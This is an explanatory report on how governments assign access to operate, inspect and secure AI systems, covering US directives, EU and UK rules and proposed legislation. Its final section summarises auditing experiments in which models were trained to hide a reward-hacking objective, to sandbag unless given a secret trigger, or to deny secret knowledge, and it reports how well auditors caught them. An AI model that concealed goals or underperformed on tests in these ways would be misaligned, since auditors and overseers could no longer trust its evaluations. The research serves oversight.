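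They would also keep a role for the developer, because a government cannot change a contract's terms on its own. But they count company leaders among the people most likely to attempt a coup, so the developer also needs checks.

A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might cancel these arrangements. Proponents accept this, but reply that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that other powerful groups would resist losing their access. Sharing administrative power also creates everyday problems. If a ministry, a parliamentary committee and a court must all approve each change to a system prompt, repairs will be slow and each body can blame the others when something goes wrong. Sharing inspection access avoids most of these problems, because nobody has to wait for an inspector before making a repair.

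### Evaluators who answer to the executive

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the American evaluators, all of which sit inside the executive branch, have every reason to check whether a model favours its developer or a foreign state, but no motive to check whether it favours the executive.

The government can also influence the AI it tests. Besides buying AI, it grants export licences for chips, enforces competition law and decides which products meet its security rules. These powers give a company more reasons to anticipate what the testers want, even if nobody orders it to bias its model. Axios describes a similar informal influence in the Trump administration's AI policy, which relies on interventions with individual companies and has few published standards.

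The Foundation cites as a precedent the pressure that Biden officials put on social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Two lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The episode is evidence that governments pressure technology companies, but it does not show that an AI company would retrain a model to please a government.

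The executive's lack of motive to investigate may also be temporary. A newly elected administration would be eager to find out whether a model had been loyal to its predecessor. But by then the harm would be done, and it could investigate only if the old model and its records had survived.

Vendors are poor substitutes for an independent evaluator. Hickok (2026) writes in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the White House budget office's December 2025 memorandum on unbiased AI lets vendors evaluate their own products.

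The Foundation would put the new evaluator in the GAO or in a new body with similar protection from the executive. In *Conflict of Interest*, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman make another version of the argument and suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress. For testing methods, the Foundation points to *AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that covers audits of training data and of finished models. The Foundation thinks companies might welcome the tests, because a company under pressure to plant a loyalty in a model could truthfully answer that the evaluator would catch it.

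Moving the evaluator to the legislature gives it a motive to look for problems, at least when the legislature and the executive are rivals, but that motive weakens when one party controls both. The Foundation also worries that access for verifying a model is access for shaping it. That concern applies to any evaluator, because a company can change its model to please even testers with read-only access.

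How far a company would go to please the evaluator's superiors depends on what they can give or withhold. The GAO doesn't grant chip licences or bring competition cases, but Congress writes the laws on AI and sets agencies' budgets, and a bad public report could cost a company sales. If the evaluator tests whether a model is loyal to the law and includes a question on which the parties disagree, the company has reason to learn which answer the committee's majority prefers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) states that "whoever pays the checker owns the checker" and gives the example of Enron, the energy company that paid its auditor millions before both firms collapsed.

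A legislative evaluator therefore only partly avoids the shaping problem. Two evaluators who report to rival superiors would do better than either alone, because a model tuned to please one would be more likely to fail the other's tests.

### A central project with a binding board

Access would be most concentrated if a government took over the development of the most advanced AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out a plan for that case without recommending it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. The plan draws on interviews with experts and on precedents such as nuclear regulation, but nobody has tried it.

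Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts and give its decisions legal force. Members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as the contractors who work there. The project would need the board's approval before training a large model, before further training, before using the model internally and before connecting it to more systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe. Each approval would require a supermajority of the board.

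Stopping would be much easier. Any worried member of the technical staff could halt a training run, though longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the president could order an immediate halt without anyone else's agreement. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur might abuse the staff's power to halt, but suggests that requiring senior approval for any pause over an hour would limit the damage. The most dangerous steps would also need the board's approval, but the board would not run the system itself.

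That key's independence depends on how its holders are appointed. One of her models is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. If a supermajority meant four votes out of five, no party could approve a step alone, but three members of one party could do so under the simple majority she suggests for less risky decisions.

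Two further groups would monitor the project from inside. An audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check that staff followed the safety rules and look for weaknesses in the rules. A separate risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint and forecast it several steps ahead. This team would not help decide how to respond to the risk, because people who want a project to continue may understate it. In a 1983 report on hazardous chemicals, the National Research Council urged a clear distinction between assessing and managing risk but did not recommend fully separate staff, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse does recommend separate staff, because the stakes are higher, and proposes regular meetings so that the groups keep sharing information.

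The board would judge technical safety and leave the strategic use of AI to others. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the concentration of power as outside her scope. A model that worked reliably and obeyed the president in everything might therefore pass every checkpoint. Davidson and colleagues would add oversight by courts and legislative committees, and rules against using the AI for personal or party gain. They advise against centralising unless it is needed to reduce other risks, though they grant that a single project might better protect the weights from foreign thieves.

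### Spies and the number of holders

Every plan to spread access faces the objection that each new holder is one more person a spy could recruit. The objection is strong when every holder can act alone with full power, as in the earlier example of a ministry with five such administrators.

But it counts people and ignores what each of them could do. Suppose, using invented figures, that each holder has a 1% chance of working for a spy. A corrupt administrator causes 100 units of damage and a corrupt inspector, who can read only settings and selected logs, causes 5. Multiplying the number of people by the chance and the damage gives the expected loss:

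| Holders | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| Five administrators | 5 × 0.01 × 100 = 5 |
| Fifteen administrators | 15 × 0.01 × 100 = 15 |
| Five administrators and ten inspectors | 5 + (10 × 0.01 × 5) = 5.5 |

Adding ten administrators triples the expected damage, while adding ten inspectors raises it by a tenth. The inspectors still make the system safer overall if they prevent more than a tenth of the damage that administrators would otherwise do.

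The result depends on what the inspectors can read. An inspector who can read the weights can copy them, and one who can take the copy away might do 100 units of damage, which would eliminate the advantage. But deep access helps auditors find hidden faults. In one experiment, auditors discovered a planted goal only when they had the model's weights and training data. A ministry can let auditors study the weights on a guarded machine that they cannot copy from, which lowers the risk without removing it. Logs need care too, because a complete record of officials' questions would tempt a spy as much as the bank regulator's emails did.

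The security reply also assumes that the current holders are safe. Davidson and colleagues regard senior insiders as the most significant threat, and warn that leaders may cite security to keep powerful AI for themselves. They accept that some abilities are too dangerous to make public, but would give these to a limited set of trusted groups and have several parties monitor their use. They think even people using AI to repair software need monitoring, since someone might find a flaw and exploit it instead of fixing it.

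### Records and alerts without administrative access

If inspecting a system is safer than administering it, overseers could have access only to inspect it. Overseers who cannot change the system cannot damage it and have no changes of their own to conceal. Clark and Wilson apply the same reasoning to computers in their rule that whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.

Forethought proposes that the US government comprehensively log its use of AI and that the law treat the logs as federal records, so that agencies could not discard them as routine data. Software would flag suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that reviews secret surveillance requests. Forethought also wants to give the GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security and let whistleblowers in that field talk freely to Congress. It suggests adding rules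 for government AI to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass.

Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than officials, because they write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can scan. This is plausible for ordinary misuse, such as an official asking for a file on a political opponent. The argument is weaker for a model with a secret loyalty, which might write nothing suspicious.

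Automatic flagging can also overwhelm the people who read the alerts. A government's staff might make 100,000 requests a day, five of them improper. If the software catches all five but wrongly flags one proper request in a thousand, the committee receives about 105 alerts a day, about 100 of them false. Someone must then sort the alerts or make the software less sensitive, and that person decides what the committee sees. If the ministry's administrators do this, they can hide their own misuse. Overseers therefore need administrative access to the flagging software and to their copy of the logs, even if they have none to the AI system.

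The strongest objection to this position is that watching an act does not stop it. Even when officials can reverse the act, an alert matters only if its recipient can summon a minister, withhold money or go to court. Forethought acknowledges that legislatures often lack access and technical capacity, and recommends training lawmakers and judges to understand AI. It also admits that some rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, which it considers a real drawback when foreign rivals are adopting it too. For irreversible acts, such as copying the weights, an overseer needs the power to refuse permission beforehand, as the board in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan has.

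## Laws and directives that assign access and security

The newest American rules on who may run, inspect and protect government AI come from the president and his staff. Two presidential memoranda from June 2026 cover national security systems, which are the government's computers for classified information, intelligence, military command and weapons. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office covers AI in civilian agencies. Other rules apply when a government wants to test a model that a company owns and runs, and most of them allow the developer to decline the test.

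### National security systems

President Trump signed NSPM-12, a memorandum on the cybersecurity of all national security systems, on 12 June 2026. The memorandum covers AI models that run on those systems but has no provisions specifically about AI.

Under the White House memorandum, the agency that owns or operates a system stays in charge of it, and the agency's head is accountable for defending the system. The Committee on National Security Systems sets the rules. A member of the National Security Council's staff chairs the committee, and its four members are the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence, the director of the Office of Management and Budget and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Each member acts through a deputy or a chief information officer, who manages an organisation's computers.

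Agencies must comply with the committee's directives. When the committee knows of or reasonably suspects a threat, it can direct an agency, through its chief information officer or chief information security officer, to take "any lawful action" in operating the affected system. The phrase is broad enough to cover switching off a model or closing every administrator's account. The agency's staff would carry out the order, so the committee can force a change without an account on the system.

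NIST's security standards are the minimum for these systems unless the committee provides otherwise. The committee could therefore add controls that FedRAMP leaves out, such as dual authorization for copying model weights, and require both the military and the intelligence agencies to follow them. It could also relax a NIST control, and the memorandum does not require it to publish its reasons.

The NSA's director, as National Manager for these systems, can issue emergency directives without waiting for the committee. He may do so if a threat is substantial, or if intelligence shows that an adversary intends to attack the systems and is able to. The directives follow the same route through the affected agency's information or security chief. They also cover systems that someone else runs on that agency's behalf, which would include those of a vendor that hosts a model for the Pentagon.

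Outside emergencies, NSPM-12 reduces the director's power. He previously issued binding operational directives, which are standing orders on security. The committee now decides which of them to keep and reissues those as its own, and the director must then rescind the originals. He holds one of the committee's four seats, but he probably has more influence than one seat would give him because the NSA supplies the committee's permanent staff and facilities.

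The NSA may also examine national security systems for weaknesses that a foreign power could exploit. It may not examine or monitor a system without advising the chief information officer of the agency that owns or operates it, but the clause gives the officer no right to refuse. This is close to unimpeded access as defined earlier.

Advance notice does little harm when examiners are looking for a technical flaw, because the flaw will still be there when they arrive. It would do more harm if they suspected the officer's own staff, who could use the time to alter the logs. Catching dishonest insiders is mainly the job of inspectors general, who work under different rules.

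The memorandum bars security measures that impede military or intelligence activities, but it does not specify who decides when a measure does so. An agency could therefore object to an order to restrict its AI system by claiming that the order would hamper a mission. New standards for reporting security incidents may not take full effect until December 2026, because the NSA director has 60 days to recommend them, the committee has another 60 to adopt them, and agencies then have 60 more to change their procedures.

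### The clause on vendors

NSPM-11, signed a week earlier, deals with AI directly. It followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and its best-known clause concerns the power a vendor keeps after selling a system.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary is able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that American personnel depend on, without the federal government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves unclear whether the exception for approval covers all of these acts or only modification. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies the exception to disabling and degrading as well, as does the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, which sums up the demand as "no 'kill switches'".

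The clause forbids the capability as well as the act, and ruling out the capability is much harder. If a vendor hosts the model, its engineers can cut the government off at any time, even if the contract penalizes the vendor for doing so. The memorandum accepts "contractual clauses or other means", so a promise may be legally sufficient. To remove the capability, an agency would have to run its own copy of the model on machines the vendor cannot reach and install every update itself.

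The memorandum makes commanders, directors and heads of agencies accountable for lawful use of AI, but it does not specify which official approves a vendor's changes, so each agency has to choose. An agency might choose its head, who has little time and may not understand the change, or a technician, who could then approve a new model alone because the clause does not require a second person to agree.

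NSPM-11 does not define a material modification. Replacing the weights surely counts, but a vendor may also adjust its filters every week or repair a security hole overnight, and it is unclear whether those changes count. An agency will wait longer for repairs if it treats all of them as material, but it loses the protection against sudden changes if it treats none of them that way.

The clause restrains vendors and adversaries but not the government's own administrators. Another part of the memorandum requires all AI these agencies adopt to be "steerable", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. Someone in or near each agency will therefore have that ability. The memorandum bans the use of AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, but it leaves agency heads to ensure that their own staff comply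 and creates no outside inspector.

The memorandum also penalises companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads must end those companies' contracts as far as the law permits. These officials can grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report them in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress.

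NSPM-11 also increases the number of places that hold AI models by ordering the intelligence, defence and energy departments to start joint exchanges of data and models within 120 days. Sharing means that agencies don't each have to build the same tool. But every agency that receives a model's weights needs administrators to look after them, and a thief can steal the model by finding just one poorly secured copy.

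Some of these gaps were supposed to close by 3 September 2026, the deadline for the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems. No such policy was publicly known by mid-October, but one may exist, since the committee also distributes its guidance on classified networks. A classified annex to the memorandum, due the same day, could name the approving officials whom the public text omits. The NSA and its partners had until 3 October to write baseline security practices for AI, which four White House officials would review before publication.

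A department can set some access rules itself by writing them into its contracts. The Pentagon's chief information officer did so in an instruction on AI-assisted programming that took effect on 8 September, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Approved AI services for the department's own software must let designated authorities audit and monitor their use. Vendors must guarantee that they will not share the government's data or use it to train outside models. A person must approve any AI-written change to functions that matter for security or safety. Developers must also record which models and versions they used, so an auditor who later finds a flaw could trace which model wrote it. The instruction covers programming, so it does not settle who may audit a model that analyses intelligence.

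### Civilian agencies

Memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget requires every agency to have a chief AI officer, who advises the agency's head, keeps a list of the agency's AI uses and promotes the adoption of AI. The officer also oversees compliance with the rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A model whose score largely decides who gets a benefit would meet this definition, but one that only summarises benefit claims might not.

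None of these duties requires administrative access, and the memorandum does not state who should have it. It mainly covers permission to use AI. Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must comment on the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.

An agency that buys its AI may have no access to the model itself. In that case, the memorandum lets the agency test the service by sending it questions, or give the vendor test data and receive the results. The second method leaves the vendor in charge of the test, so sending questions is better, though it could still miss a planted trigger. Once the system is in use, the agency must also monitor it for changes, which could help catch a vendor or administrator who replaces the model.

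The chief AI officer can waive the high-impact rules for a particular system if following them would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must make the decision personally, give the reasons in writing, and report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days. The officer must also certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

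An agency's chief AI officer both promotes AI and decides when to waive the rules on its use. In the larger agencies, a governance board provides some check on that officer. The agency's deputy head chairs the board, the chief AI officer is vice-chair, and its members include people responsible for cybersecurity, law, privacy and civil rights. The memorandum assigns the board to coordinate and govern AI but gives it no vote on waivers.

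The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its systems. The agency's chief information officer appoints a senior security officer, whom most agencies call the chief information security officer. Security must be that person's main duty. M-25-21 does not change these powers, so the security officer can insist on stronger protection for an AI system that the chief AI officer wants to deploy quickly.

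That independence is weaker if both officers have the same superior. M-25-21 allows an agency to make its chief information officer the chief AI officer as well, in which case one person would promote AI, manage the computers and appoint the security chief. A security chief who objected to a new system would then be objecting to their own boss's plans. An agency could avoid this by appointing a separate chief AI officer or letting the security chief take objections directly to the agency's head.

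The cyberdefence agency CISA issues binding directives to civilian agencies, much as the Committee on National Security Systems does for secret systems. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave CISA 30 days to issue new directives that would speed up the defence of civilian systems against advanced AI.

The Department of Homeland Security has since loosened its own controls. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a revised directive effective September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses of AI. The waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, and the officer must consult other officials and record the reasons. The directive also covers AI in the department's national security systems, which M-25-21 excludes.

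In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that the officer can lift a ban without independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center doubted that having to comply with other policies would constrain the officer much, because a capable officer could always write a justification. Where M-25-21 applies, the department should still have to report and publish waivers. The criticism is stronger for bans found only in the department's directive, such as its ban on improper large-scale monitoring of individuals, because no government-wide rule requires the officer to publish waivers of those bans. Neither critic cited a waiver that the officer had granted.

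### Early access to developers' models

A government needs access from the developer to learn what a new model can do before its release. In the United States this access is voluntary, and the main text on it is Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order creates a category of "covered frontier models". Agencies are to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber operations. The NSA's director decides the level of ability at which a model is covered, but must consult the national cyber director, CISA and others. The order gives the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security until 1 August 2026 to design a framework for working with developers.

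Under this framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids. The 30 days cover only the period before that limited release, so the public might wait longer. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

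The order does not specify whether officials receive an account on the developer's servers or a copy of the weights, which would be much worse to lose. It requires "appropriate" protection against cyberattack, insiders and disclosure, and leaves the details to the framework. It does not name an office responsible for providing that protection or accountable for a leak.

The order also allows limits on what the government does with a model during those 30 days, but developers and officials must agree on them. Such limits matter because an intelligence agency could use a model that finds software flaws to prepare its own operations while the developer believed the agency was only testing it.

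Under the framework, developers can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners who may also use the model, which gives the government a share in one administrative power. A testing arrangement would therefore give officials some influence over a model's release, even if they never change its settings.

The NSA does much of this work. Its director decides which models are covered and can issue emergency directives for national security systems. Under NSPM-11, the agency also helps write test methods for AI in those systems and form partnerships with companies to secure their models. The NSA's rare expertise in attacking and defending computers is a good reason to involve it. But it also uses frontier models, so the office that sets the threshold for early access may want that access for its own operations. The order requires the director to consult others, but not to get their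 approval.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in the voluntary framework. Developers may decline to take part, the criteria may leave out important models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could also attract attackers. The report adds that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves organisations' roles in some technical work unclear. It also discusses the framework alongside the administration's other methods, such as requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A company that knows the government can do this may find it hard to refuse a voluntary test.

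The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has a longer record of testing. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let it receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. The public could therefore know that a test had taken place without learning how much access the testers had. Executive Order 14409 lists NIST among the offices to consult, while the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work.

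### European and British access

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office a legal right to access and evaluate a general-purpose model. The office can use this right to check whether the developer is following the Act, if the documents it has requested are insufficient. It can also use it to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

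The Commission may request access through an API, which lets software send questions to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 92 does not mention model weights by name, so a developer could argue about whether it must show them. The Commission must state its reasons and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It must adopt implementing rules that set out the detailed arrangements, including how it selects those experts.

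Article 78 protects what the evaluators learn. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, keep trade secrets and source code confidential, and delete the data once they no longer need it. The duty of confidentiality also covers others who help apply the Act, such as the outside experts. A European office that receives a developer's secrets therefore has a legal duty to guard them, while Executive Order 14409 leaves open whether a receiving office has such a duty. The European duty is general and does not specify whether evaluators must work on a guarded machine or how many people may hold an account.

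The Commission can compel a developer to cooperate, so a company cannot avoid scrutiny by declining to take part. But the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. As a result, the Act gives its evaluators no access to the systems where governments are most likely to keep secrets.

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models but has no legal power to demand access to them. It relies on developers' agreement, and the developer decides what to provide. A cooperative developer can offer far more than a law would require, including a version of the model without its safeguards, which helps testers see what the model could do for an attacker who bypassed those safeguards. But the developer can also choose to offer less the next year. The institute must also protect whatever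 it receives, both to prevent misuse and because a leak would give developers a reason to stop cooperating.

### The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require the largest AI developers to undergo independent inspection. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes the inspectors as independent verification organisations, private bodies that a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license. A frontier developer would have to retain one if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

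The verifier would have access to unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time". A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level. If the verifier found an imminent risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

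The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the courts. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, and the bill keeps this power separate from the job of inspecting models.

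One weakness is that each developer would hire its own verifier, much as Enron paid its own auditor. The bill tries to address this through federal licensing and an annual GAO report on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry. Assigning verifiers at random would address it more directly, but the summary does not include this.

The bill also does little to address concerns about the government's own use of AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and its inspectors would visit companies rather than ministries. It could still help a ministry that buys models, because large developers would have to publish how they protect their weights and report any theft to the under secretary.

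The administration has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In late September 2026, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that covers their internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A company that broke them would face embarrassment and perhaps lose government goodwill.

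Trump then created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his administration's new name for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October that Clayton would lead it and that it would consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others. It has 120 days to make recommendations. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that, after the group's first meeting, Clayton said it had set out how to make sure companies carry out the accord. The group also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers that includes "model control and accountability".

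Its reported charter raises the possibility of legally requiring AI companies to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement have begun work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The government would learn of a stolen model sooner if companies had to report it, but a reporting requirement alone would not let an inspector examine the model. The published accounts of the charter mention no duty on agencies to report their own misuse of AI.

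The task force's chair and all three vice-chairs are executive officials, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. Representative Lori Trahan, whose office published the summary of the FRONTIER Act, objected that the task force had no durable strategy with authority from Congress. A new president could dissolve the task force or rewrite its recommendations, whereas repealing a statute takes a vote. But the task force can start work at once, while the FRONTIER Act would still need licensing rules before any verifier could begin.

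### Who operates, inspects and secures

These laws and directives are good evidence of how governments assign powers, but not of who has administrative access in practice. If Berulis's account of the National Labor Relations Board is right, a reader of the board's rules would have seen limits on privileged access but not the instruction to bypass them. Investigators need account lists and logs to learn what happened.

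In the table, "left open" means that the public text does not assign the job to a particular office. The entries for voluntary access describe what happens when a developer agrees to take part.

| Regime | Who operates the system | Who inspects it | Who secures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-12, national security systems | The agency that owns or runs it, or a contractor on its behalf | The NSA, after advising the agency's chief information officer | The agency's head, under the committee's directives and the NSA director's emergency directives |
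| NSPM-11, AI for national security | The agency or its vendor | Left open; the NSA and the intelligence director help to write test methods | The agency; approval of vendors' changes left open |
| M-25-21 and the 2014 security act, civilian agencies | The agency or its vendor | A reviewer inside the agency for high-impact AI | The chief information security officer, under CISA's directives |
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer | Federal agencies, for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Left open; access must carry appropriate protection |
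| NIST's agreements with developers | The developer | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, before and after release | Depends on the agreement |
| EU AI Act | The developer | The AI Office or experts whom the Commission appoints | The developer for the model; the authorities for the data they obtain |
| UK AI Security Institute | The developer | The institute | Depends on the agreement |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer | A licensed verifier that the developer retains | The developer, under a published plan |

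## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Laws that give evaluators access to AI models seldom specify whether that access includes the weights. This matters for security because a thief could steal much less from an auditor who can only send the model questions. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested what such an auditor misses. They planted a behaviour in a model, kept it secret from the auditors and counted how often the auditors found it.

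### The argument against queries alone

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into levels. An auditor with black-box access can send a model questions and read its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and the signals that pass through it while it produces an answer, and train it further. With outside-the-box access, the auditor can see how the developer made the system, including its training data, code and internal test results. At the time, outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on black-box access.

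Casper and colleagues were mainly concerned that good answers prove little. Auditors can't try every possible question, so they choose the ones that seem relevant and may miss a behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions. A developer who knows the questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that panders to its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't pander. The evidence would be stronger if the auditor could also show that the model's internal signals contain no information about whether a user is conservative or liberal, because the model would then have nothing to base the pandering on.

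*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least the ability to query the system, because queries show how it behaves in practice. It also notes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, which is a security risk. According to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, the access required depends on the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to find unlawful discrimination, but commenters told the agency that auditors might need much more access to judge what a malicious user could do with an advanced model.

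Casper and colleagues drew on existing research and did not stage an audit of their own. The later experiments support part of their argument.

### The auditing game at Anthropic

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means seeking a high score from whatever grades the model's answers instead of doing the job the score is meant to measure. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

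*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that auditors succeeded only with the model's weights and training data, and that the team limited to queries failed.

This is the clearest evidence that deeper access helps, but it comes from one model and four teams, so differences in skill or luck could explain some of it. The game also did not test access to the weights and access to the data separately. A ministry would want to know which mattered, because it could share the data without risking the theft of the model. The teams also did not have to distinguish the model from innocent ones built to mislead them, so the game provides little evidence about false alarms.

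### The UK institute's game

The UK's AI Security Institute did include innocent models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether auditors can detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. If a model hid its skill at hacking, for example, a ministry might secure it too weakly.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they performed below their real ability unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three did not, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. The third was a small model the red team had padded to look like a large one. A blue team of similar size received the weights of all five models and had to identify the ones that sandbagged.

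In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal signals, but could not train the models. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It wrongly concluded that all three innocent models were sandbagging, and it cleared one of the two sandbagging models, calling it the only model that should be deployed.

The team already had evidence against the model it cleared. It had built probes, simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal signals, and they gave high readings for this model on many tests. But double negatives also set off the probes, and the team could not tell the true alarms from the false ones. It relied mostly on prompting instead, which led it to the wrong conclusion. In this phase, access to the model's internals gave the auditors a correct warning, but they did not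 trust it enough to use it.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. The team expected one example to improve an innocent model only slightly, but to bring out abilities that a sandbagger already had. A single example restored the full performance of the sandbagger the team had missed. The team also withdrew its accusation against one innocent model, but it became less suspicious of the sandbagger it had caught earlier, and so finished with two correct verdicts out of five. It had run out of time to train that sandbagger on the one kind of task where the model underperformed. When the researchers did so after the game, one example raised the model's score by 35 percentage points.

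Training caused false alarms too. It added 10 points to the science test score of a model that was not sandbagging, and the team continued to suspect that model. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train away any possible sandbagging before they measure a model's abilities, whether or not anyone can prove it was there.

By the second phase, the blue team had more total time as well as more access, so access may not explain all of the improvement. The red team's efforts also made a large difference. In an earlier trial, where the models were simpler and had no distracting habits, the blue team spent only 40 person-hours. It identified one of the two sandbagging models from transcripts and wrongly flagged none.

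### When better queries beat a look inside

Two other groups used AI systems as auditors, so they could repeat each test many times. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The information was the user's gender, a secret word or an encoded instruction.

The most effective methods worked without access to the model's internals. The auditor wrote the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and the model completed the sentence. This method and a close variant succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the encoded instruction. Reading the internals also helped in those two cases, but less. No method worked well when auditors asked directly for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without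 drawing on its secret, which leaves little trace of the secret in its internals. Reading the internals was more useful while the models answered ordinary questions.

AuditBench is a larger collection of 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, ranging from flattery to a slight preference for one country's interests, and trained four models to show each one. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation. The table gives the agent's success rate for some of the tools.

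| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second AI model writing varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's side of the conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the opening words of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three methods without the help | 34.5% to 35.0% |
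| Summaries from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal signals towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only queries, but they beat ordinary chat only when a second AI model supplied many different inputs. The results depended as much on how well the agent used its access as on the access it had.

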